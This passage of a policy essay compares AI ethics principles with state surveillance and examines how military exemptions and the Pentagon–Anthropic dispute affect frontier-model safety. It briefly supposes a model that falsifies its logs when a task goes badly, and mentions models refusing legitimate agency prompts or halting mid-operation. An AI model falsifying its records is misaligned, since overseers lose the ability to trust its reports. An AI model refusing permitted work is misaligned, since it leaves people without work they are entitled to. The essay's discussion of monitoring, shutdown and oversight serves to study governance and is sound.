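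The legal and social parts of the exercise contain no questions about surveillance, policing, intelligence or defence, and the other parts deal with matters like patents and internet connections, so a country could complete it without mentioning its intelligence agencies. The closest questions are whether people can request information about AI in the public sector, and whether the government tells them when a system profiles them "in the provision of public services".

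UNESCO (2025) reported in a paper for a UN commission on science and technology that more than 70 countries were taking part by November 2025. The findings it selected are mainly about capacity. Internet connectivity in Kenya was 17 per cent in rural areas and 44 per cent in towns, Indonesia was spending 0.2 per cent of its GDP on research and development, and Chilean ministries had trouble coordinating their data. Governments and donors can use this information, but it describes where countries stood at one moment, and UNESCO does not intend it as a ranking or a verdict on compliance.

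UNESCO also says it helped 60 member states in 2024 to bring the principles into national laws and policies. Receiving help does not mean a state passed a law, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, still described the effort as in its early stages. Repeating the assessments in the same countries after a few years would at least show what had changed.

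### What the G20 scores measure

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto judges governments individually. For each commitment, its researchers give every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for failure, and then average the scores. They have used this method on AI commitments more than once. The *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022), which the group produced with a research centre at a Russian presidential academy, covers what members did between November 2021 and October 2022.

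Compliance scores can only be as demanding as the promises they measure. In the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024), the AI commitment is to "work together" to promote international cooperation and further discussions on governing AI. A government can keep that promise by sending delegates to meetings, so it could earn full marks even if its police used facial recognition on everyone in the capital.

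### Surveillance in four countries

UNESCO's sentence on mass surveillance, which governments added to the experts' draft, is specific enough to test. If it restrained states, some of those that adopted it in November 2021 should have reduced their mass surveillance afterwards or dropped plans to expand it.

The broadest data, however, suggest that government use of AI surveillance has spread. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, searched public sources and found 75 of 176 countries using AI to watch the public in 2019, and 97 of 179 in a 2022 update, a rise from 43 to 54 per cent. Part of the increase is probably an artefact, because the update also covers "big data" techniques and more sources had become available. His index doesn't separate lawful uses from abusive ones. The growth also began before UNESCO adopted its text. The European Parliament's *Digital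 technologies as a means of repression and social control* (2021), finished seven months before the adoption, already lists the expansion of biometric surveillance as a trend.

A closer look at four countries with different political systems avoids some of these problems.

| State | Before November 2021 | Since then | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | South Wales Police used live facial recognition from 2017; the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful | Police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice the 2023 total, according to the Guardian | Courts and a data protection regulator |
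| India | Police used face matching to identify more than 1,100 people after the Delhi riots of 2020, the home minister told parliament | A national database for police and intelligence agencies gained face matching in December 2025 | Courts, but no statute on facial recognition |
| Russia | Moscow brought facial recognition into its citywide camera network in 2020 | Police used the cameras to detain protesters, as Reuters found in court records in 2023 | A European court ruling that Russia does not accept |
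| China | Xinjiang's police ran a platform that picked out residents for investigation | Rules in force since June 2025 restrict face recognition but allow cameras in public places for public security | None independent of the ruling party |

In Britain, the judges objected in 2020 that police officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to point the cameras, and that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. Police leaders wrote new guidance, and forces resumed using facial recognition on a much larger scale. In 2024 Parliament relaxed the safeguards on some large datasets held by the intelligence agencies, which wanted to use such data to train AI. Britain still has better checks than the other three countries, but it had most of them before it endorsed the UNESCO principles.

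The most detailed evidence comes from India. *Artificial Intelligence and Surveillance in India*, by the digital rights group SFLC.in, reviews the surveillance systems that the authorities installed or expanded in 2025. Before Independence Day, police in Delhi linked cameras to a database of 300,000 suspects. Police in one district of Maharashtra and one of Odisha began scoring repeat offenders on their risk of reoffending. At railway stations in Guwahati, 135 cameras can raise an alert if a person stays in one place for more than five seconds.

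The largest project in the review is NATGRID, the database in the table. Its new tool, Gandiva, can match a suspect's photograph and help officers link it to bank, tax, hospital, airline and telecoms records. The home ministry has asked state governments to use the platform liberally. SFLC.in found no statute that authorises facial recognition for crowd control, and doubts that many of these systems would pass the Indian Supreme Court's 2017 test, which requires any intrusion on privacy to be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

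SFLC.in campaigns on these issues, and its list is not a complete count and makes no comparison with 2021. But much of the information comes from authorities that were proud of the systems, so there is little reason to doubt that the systems exist. *India’s Global AI Pitch Masks a Troubling Reality at Home*, published by Tech Policy Press, also describes police in major cities adopting AI for mass surveillance and predictive policing, and warns of the danger to Muslims, Dalits and Adivasis.

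India's work with UNESCO continued separately. In February 2026, two months after the NATGRID upgrade, its technology ministry and UNESCO launched a report on the country's readiness for ethical AI, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). That same month, civil society researchers called on India to prohibit facial recognition for mass surveillance, according to Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India’s AI governance* (2026). India had accepted much the same idea at UNESCO more than four years earlier. A bill introduced in 2025 would restrict some surveillance uses, but India still had no binding AI statute in April 2026, according to Global Voices' *India’s race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026).

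The clearest judicial finding concerns Russia. In 2019 Moscow police used facial recognition to track down Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of an arrested protester. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this use of the technology violated his rights to privacy and free expression. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court, and Russia does not carry out such rulings. Reuters' findings suggest that Russian police used facial recognition more after 2021, especially against opponents of the war in Ukraine.

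The comparison is weakest for China because most of the leaked police material on Xinjiang dates from 2018 or earlier. The new face recognition rules, however, keep the public security exception from the 2021 data protection law.

### Cause and definition

Surveillance grew after 2021, but it might have grown more without UNESCO's sentence. For example, 105 countries might have been using these tools in 2022 instead of 97. Researchers would normally test this by comparing states that endorsed the text with states that didn't, but all 193 UNESCO members adopted it on the same day. The only UN members outside UNESCO at the time were the United States, Israel and Liechtenstein, which would make a poor control group for the rest of the world.

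The OECD principles look more promising as a test because Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine adhered later than the first 42 governments, so a researcher could check whether each country changed course after it joined. But governments choose when to join, and one that has just written an AI strategy is probably more likely to do so. In that case, the strategy would explain the endorsement rather than result from it.

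The timing of a change can also mislead people about its cause. Associated Press reporters who visited Xinjiang in 2021 found that many of the surveillance cameras in Kashgar were gone, although fear and less visible forms of control remained. They published this in October, a month before UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation. If the cameras had been removed that winter instead, someone would surely have credited the Recommendation.

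UNESCO's members left "mass surveillance" undefined, so it is also unclear which systems count. British police regard live facial recognition as targeted, because they compare each face with a watchlist and say they delete the data of people who don't match. NATGRID is similarly hard to classify, because it gives access to records on a large part of the population, but an officer may start each search with one suspect. Both systems are mass surveillance if the definition depends on how many people's data the state examines or can access, but neither clearly is if it depends on whom officers are looking for.

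In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's former system for intercepting communications in bulk had violated the right to privacy because it lacked adequate safeguards, but accepted that states may intercept in bulk with sufficient safeguards. UNESCO's sentence has no exception for safeguards. Anyone testing compliance with it has to choose a definition first, which may determine the result.

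### What followed when states ratified human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are easier to study, because states ratified them in different years and there are decades of data on what they did afterwards. In an early study, *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties often did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

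Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui reached a similar result in their 2005 study of "empty promises". They graded 153 governments each year on a five-point scale of killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, using reports from Amnesty International and the US State Department. They compared these grades with how many of the six main treaties each government had ratified, adjusting for its past record and for factors such as wealth, democracy and war. Governments that had ratified more treaties were no less repressive, and in some analyses they were more repressive.

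The political scientist Christopher Fariss has since cast doubt on the grades, arguing in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that monitors now look harder for abuse and classify more acts as abuse. This makes a government appear to get worse when its conduct hasn't changed. After correcting for this with a statistical model, he found that states that had ratified the Convention against Torture treated people better on average than states that had not. This finding seriously weakens the claim that ratification made things worse, though it doesn't prove that the treaty caused the better treatment. Feldstein's surveillance index may have the same flaw, since journalists and campaigners have also learned where to look.

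Beth Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) asks the more useful question of where treaties work. She expected them to matter mainly inside a country, by putting an issue on the political agenda, giving people grounds to sue, and encouraging them to organise. People need both a motive and the means to do this. In a settled democracy they have little motive because most already have the rights in question, and under a harsh dictatorship organising is too dangerous, so the effect should be largest in countries between these extremes.

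Simmons tested this on several treaties, with data on most of the world's countries over several decades. Governments that already intend to behave well may be the ones that ratify, so her models used factors that affect ratification but probably not conduct, such as how many neighbouring states had ratified and how difficult the domestic ratification procedure was. The results broadly fitted her theory. Ratifying the Convention against Torture was associated with less torture in countries that had some experience of democracy but had not been stable democracies throughout, and with little change elsewhere. Ratifying the convention on women's rights was associated with better access to education for girls. The gains were modest, and the method is valid only if neighbours' ratifications don't affect conduct in some other way.

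### From treaties to voluntary texts

Simmons's favourable findings apply only partly to UNESCO's Recommendation. People can often rely in court on a treaty their country has ratified, but the Recommendation creates no rights that a judge can enforce. Ratification also usually requires a debate or vote in parliament, which makes the public aware of the change. Few Indians or Britons are likely to know that their governments came out against mass surveillance in 2021. Campaigners can still use the text to organise and to embarrass ministers, but Simmons's theory suggests that this will work best in countries like India, where people have reasons to complain and some freedom to do so, and that it is unlikely to work in China.

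The discouraging findings probably apply better to the AI principles, since a promise that demands less is easier to make insincerely. The closest quantitative evidence concerns companies. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), by Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash, examined more than 3,000 American firms between 2000 and 2010, some of which joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary code on human rights, labour and the environment with weak monitoring. Members improved on superficial measures but did worse than non-members on the costly ones. Unlike states, firms have customers to impress and can go bankrupt, but the monitoring of the AI principles is at least as weak.

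A voluntary text can sometimes have much more effect than this. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which the Soviet Union signed mainly to secure recognition of Europe's borders, was not legally binding. Dissidents in Moscow set up a group in 1976 to monitor compliance with its human rights provisions, and others followed in Eastern Europe. Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that these movements helped to bring down communist rule. Historians dispute how much they contributed compared with economic failure and Gorbachev's decisions. The signatories also held regular follow-up conferences where Western diplomats could raise individual cases, and the AI principles have no equivalent for surveillance.

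### Texts that shaped laws and courts that stopped programmes

There is good evidence that the OECD's text shaped at least one important law, though more through its definition of AI than through its principles. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI as software made with techniques listed in an annex, which included ordinary statistical methods. Legislators replaced the list with wording close to the OECD's, which changed which systems the law covers, including which police systems. The EU negotiations probably influenced the OECD's definition too, because OECD members revised it while the negotiations were under way and wanted the two definitions to match.

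The principles have mostly produced other guidance. The OECD reports that its principles were the basis for the non-binding ones in Britain's 2023 plan for regulating AI, and that Israel drew on them for a similar draft. The OECD principles therefore influenced civil policy, but neither document forced a security agency to change a system.

No government is publicly known to have ended a surveillance programme because of UNESCO's sentence. Judges who have stopped government systems have relied on binding law. The South Wales ruling rested on the right to privacy, data protection law and equality law. In February 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch system that combined personal data from several agencies to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The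 Netherlands had endorsed the OECD's principles on transparency and human rights nine months earlier, and its government continued to defend SyRI in court until the ruling.

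## Whether security exemptions reach frontier AI models

A frontier model can do thousands of jobs, unlike SyRI, the single-purpose system that a Dutch court halted. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sells them to office workers and defence agencies, and its own engineers also use them. An exemption defined by use has to divide such a model into a part that safety commitments cover and a part they don't. But developers determine much of a model's safety or danger during training, before anyone uses it for civilian or defence work.

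American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also had Claude Gov, a line of models for national security users, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov's terms of use had fewer restrictions than the commercial ones, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

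Developers can fairly easily vary terms of use and refusals for each customer, but a fault from training will probably be in every version of a model. One solution is to stop classifying frontier AI by use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. Under such a statute, a company could still owe its duties on training and testing after it sold a model to an army. The army's own conduct would need a separate rule.

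### Governments as users in the frontier texts

Since 2023, governments and companies have written several voluntary texts specifically about frontier models. The four compared here contain no express exemption for defence or national security. They also contain almost no provisions addressed to governments that use frontier models themselves, so those governments have little to be exempt from.

| Text | Who accepted it | Main content | Governments as users |
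|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Study shared risks; developers bear special responsibility for safety | A general statement that everyone should use AI safely |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Assess risks, set limits, and stop if a model would exceed them | Nothing |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission | Tests before deployment, shared incident reports, perhaps a new institution | Human control of AI, and use in line with international law |
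| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine countries and about ten companies | Common evaluations, shutdown mechanisms, information on incidents | Nothing specific; governments appear as "policy makers" |

The Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, has the widest support. Its signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and placed a particularly strong responsibility on "actors developing frontier AI capabilities". That phrase isn't limited to companies, so it would cover a defence ministry that trained its own frontier model. But when the signatories listed areas where AI was already in use, they included housing, health, education and justice and left out defence. They also accepted that national approaches may differ, which is probably enough for a security service to justify an exemption.

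At Seoul, companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model and, as appropriate, before and during training. Each also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them. These promises don't depend on who the customer is, and a company that delivers a model to a classified network has deployed it, so on the plain wording they still apply. Companies may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, but they should still share more detail with trusted bodies, including their home governments. The commitments don't require governments to share any safety information in return.

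The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has the broadest wording on use. The leaders who signed it wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They made no exception for armed forces, but they didn't define control. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, by evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification". If a security exemption made inspectors skip every model on a military network, they couldn't verify much about a country that kept its best models there. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories when Finland published the text on 21 September.

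### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

The newest text came out of a meeting President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The text is separate from the statement that Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris in February 2025, and is much more specific.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework should concentrate on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over the models. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

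Developers make a firmer commitment on shutdown, agreeing to build mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control, including during training and internal use". Neither the OECD's 2024 clause on overriding and decommissioning AI systems nor UNESCO's passages on oversight mention training runs.

The commitments on incident reporting are vaguer. The signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" but set no deadline for reporting an incident. They only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents and failures of control, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Governments do commit to offering confidential channels for whistle-blowers, who could be important where a developer works on secret contracts.

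The closest thing to a security exemption is in the passage on publication. The signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, and nobody has defined "non-sensitive". Some limit is sensible, since a full report on how a model helped testers design a pathogen would itself be dangerous. But the signatories largely decide for themselves what is sensitive, and the limit applies most readily to the evaluations the declaration emphasises. A government institute could report that a model had failed a biological weapons test and withhold only the prompts, or it could withhold the failure too and still claim to have kept its commitment.

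Copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Dutch copy lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six, without Japan, Sierra Leone or the United Kingdom, but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. According to Canada's page, the list was still being updated, which probably explains the difference. Unlike the Canadian copy, the Dutch copy also includes "verification" among the areas that urgently need results.

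If the Dutch list is right, Britain's behaviour makes more sense than it did after New Delhi. In 2025 Britain complained that the first Paris statement said too little about national security, and this text is mostly about dangers that worry security officials.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth. It sets no shared limit on acceptable risk, so two companies could run the same evaluation, get the same alarming result and reach opposite decisions about release. Washington's objection to global control of AI doesn't fully explain why it didn't sign, because the signatories left safety standards to "competent national authorities".

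### One model from training to a classified network

Suppose an American company that accepted both the Seoul commitments and the Paris Declaration trains a new general-purpose model. It plans to sell the model to the public and expects the Pentagon to want it too.

Both sets of commitments apply during training, so the company should assess risks throughout and be able to stop the run. No security exemption applies yet, because the model has no particular purpose. Even the EU's exemption, the most detailed in binding law, requires an exclusively military, defence or security purpose. If a defence ministry trained the model itself, it would come under the Bletchley wording on developers, provided its government had signed, but it would have made none of the companies' promises.

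The company then tests whether the model can help someone break into a power grid or make a nerve agent. It may invite outside evaluators, and a government laboratory may run tests that draw on classified knowledge. This is the first stage at which security limits the commitments, and it restricts only what the public learns about the tests.

Next, the company's engineers use the model on their own code and experiments, perhaps for months. UNESCO's recommendation on testing concerns systems headed for the market, so it may not help at this stage. The Paris commitment on shutdown explicitly covers internal use. No security exemption applies here either, unless the engineers are working on a secret contract, and then outsiders may never hear about a failure.

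Voluntary principles and laws apply most fully to models released to the public. Before release, the company should have kept the risks below its own thresholds and disclosed the model's known weaknesses. The OECD and UNESCO principles apply as usual, and if the company sells the model in Europe, EU law requires evaluations and reports of serious incidents. The US government may also have asked for access before release.

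Once the Pentagon installs a copy of Claude Gov on a classified network, the limits in Anthropic's terms of use are purely contractual. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" a model after delivering it. Anthropic also can't see the prompts. A monitoring tool scores them for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the tool can't intervene. The parties did not dispute these details in court.

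The Paris commitment on shutdown covers operations "within their control", so it stops applying to the developer once the model is delivered. The developer also can't report incidents it never learns about. It hasn't invoked a security exemption, and the Pentagon hasn't needed one, because the way they install the model has the same effect. After delivery, safety depends mostly on American defence policy and on the tests that the Pentagon and its cloud providers run before approving each new model.

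California's law on frontier developers, in force since January 2026, contains an explicit exemption. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government.

The Pentagon might retrain its copy of the model to refuse less, in which case the company's earlier tests would have been run on a somewhat different model. The Paris signatories acknowledged the danger of removing safeguards but did not promise to keep them. Military staff might also discover that the model falsifies its logs when a task goes badly, while hospitals and banks could be running a civilian version with the same fault. The Paris signatories committed to sharing information and early warnings, but the United States did not sign, so that commitment does not cover the Pentagon.

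### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Contract terms were the only control Anthropic still had over a model it could no longer see. In late 2025, the Pentagon asked it to give up those terms and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These resemble UNESCO's provisions on life-and-death decisions and mass surveillance, though Anthropic's surveillance restriction protects only Americans.

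Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the company's training and testing did not show Claude to be safe for autonomous weapons or surveillance. A mistake by an autonomous weapon could be grave, and Claude could not yet operate one reliably. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful even though legislators had never considered it. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

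The Pentagon's main argument was about who should decide on military operations. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them, and President Trump wrote that such decisions belonged to the commander-in-chief. This is a good democratic point, since nobody elected Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also had practical worries. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

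On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of Pentagon work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

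Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. By then, government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and backed away from the claim that Anthropic could tamper with it remotely. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, but she struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one designation.

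The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The designation rested on a 2018 law on government supply-chain security, and the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

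Katsas's worry deserves more weight than the claim about remote tampering, because a model could refuse an order without anybody at Anthropic touching it. But the limits in dispute were contract terms, which can't make a model stop. If the Pentagon is concerned about how Claude was trained to behave, it could look for unwanted refusals in the tests it already runs on each model before use. The opinion also shows that security officials can see a safety feature very differently from the governments and companies in Paris, which wanted assurance that someone could halt a model. Two judges in Washington accepted the possibility that a model might halt as grounds for banning its maker.

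The designation under the 2018 law still stands. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned that American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands. The case remained open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Retired senior officers have filed briefs supporting Anthropic, as have employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed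 panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### OpenAI's contract and principles

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI says the contract sets three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. It restated these limits on 8 July in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) and published a set of principles for such work the same day.

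On paper, OpenAI's terms are close to what Anthropic wanted, and it isn't obvious why the Pentagon accepted them and punished Anthropic. The companies may define the forbidden uses differently. In its principles, OpenAI opposes domestic surveillance that is "unauthorized or unconstrained". That wording might allow a programme covering the whole population if Congress authorised it and constrained it a little. Anthropic argued that authorisation under old law is not enough. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was a competitor writing at a bitter moment.

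OpenAI's position on weapons is also more permissive than its summary suggests. It requires humans to make informed decisions about the conditions for deployment, including the type of target and limits on time and area, but not about "every discrete system action". A drone that selects and attacks tanks within a set area for an hour could arguably meet this requirement. OpenAI considers this position consistent with its contractual ban on directing autonomous weapons, but someone who read only the ban would probably expect something stricter. The principles are still more precise about human control than the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and OpenAI warns that a reviewer who merely defers to the machine isn't exercising judgment.

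The company justifies working with armed forces by arguing that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves and that elected institutions should decide how to use it. It supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons for the same reason. It accepts that it may have limited visibility into sensitive deployments, and wants government overseers with proper access to monitor them, with audit logs or automatic misuse detectors where the risk is high enough. This arrangement is sound if the overseers exist, but the Pentagon's responsible AI division was badly short of staff in February.

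Private limits of this kind are also easy to lose, because a supplier can rewrite its principles and a government can switch to a supplier that has none. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns.

### Government access before release

Security agencies have also gained a role before models are released. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the US government could get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*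 (Lawfare, October 2026) described the outcome as a licensing system in practice.

The case for early access is strong. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power stations, the people who defend that software need to know before criminals do. Anthropic had already acted on this reasoning in April. It briefed officials on its Mythos model before making it available outside the company, and later gave government partners access for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency deployed Mythos soon afterwards, although the agency is part of the department that had just declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

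The case against the present arrangement is more about secrecy and leverage than testing. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what officials test for or what result would delay a release. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon might hesitate to turn down a voluntary request from the same government. An agency with a month's early access to a model could use it to find software flaws for its own operations before helping anyone fix them, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

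### Whether security concern produces more safety

Critics of exemptions expect security agencies to use them to escape safety rules, and the Pentagon's campaign for "any lawful use" supports that expectation. The Pentagon went further than seeking an exemption, because it tried to remove limits that a supplier had set for itself. Anthropic says the designation imposed on it as a penalty has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

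Fear of attack has probably done more than the ethics principles to get governments to test frontier models. At Bletchley in 2023, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies that states should have a role in testing models before and after release, partly because of critical national security risks. The Paris commitments on evaluation have a similar emphasis. OpenAI describes a growing partnership with the British government on cyber defence, testing and evaluation. UNESCO's members also recommended testing in 2021. The US government took two frontier models off the market for 19 days, but no government is publicly known to have held one back because of UNESCO's recommendation.

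This kind of testing is narrow, however. Security officials check whether a model could help someone build weapons or hack systems, and perhaps whether humans could lose control of it. They have less reason to check whether it misidentifies people from minorities or makes it easy for a police force to read everyone's messages. Some agencies might consider that surveillance ability useful. A government that both tests and buys models also has mixed motives, because it wants the dangerous capabilities for itself. Security concerns can therefore replace the ethics texts in addressing catastrophic misuse by outsiders, but they are a poor substitute in addressing misuse by the state.

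### Which safety measures survive a military exemption

If governments exempted the military versions of frontier models from every voluntary commitment, the effects would vary by safety measure. The table assumes the usual case, in which a company trains the model and an armed force runs its own copy.

| Safety measure | For the military version | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety training | Survives | The copy keeps it unless someone retrains the model |
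| Power to stop training or internal use | Survives | The model is still in the company's hands |
| Tests of the original model for dangerous capabilities | Mostly survive | The results hold until the armed forces change the model or give it new tools |
| Tests in the actual military setting | Depend on defence policy | Only the armed forces and their contractors have access |
| Limits on permitted uses | Survive only by contract | The developer can't enforce them technically |
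| Emergency shutdown | Passes to the armed forces | The developer has no connection to the copy |
| Monitoring by the developer | Fails | The developer can't see the prompts |
| Independent evaluation and publication | Fail without cleared evaluators | The system and the results are secret |
| Incident reports to other users | Fail | Nobody outside the network learns of the fault |

The measures that survive the exemption mostly take effect before a model is delivered, which is a reason to put the strongest commitments at that stage. They survive only while armed forces buy models made for general use. If a defence ministry trained its own frontier model, the exemption would also cover the training run, and no company could stop it.

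Incident reporting looks like the easiest failure to fix. A military that keeps its use of a model secret could still tell the developer that the model falsifies its logs. American agencies already face a similar choice when they discover a flaw in commercial software. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several departments decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret for intelligence use. A similar process for AI models would give hospitals and banks some protection from faults that the military finds first. It would also share the existing process's weakness, because an agency that could exploit the same fault in a rival's model would have a reason not to report it.
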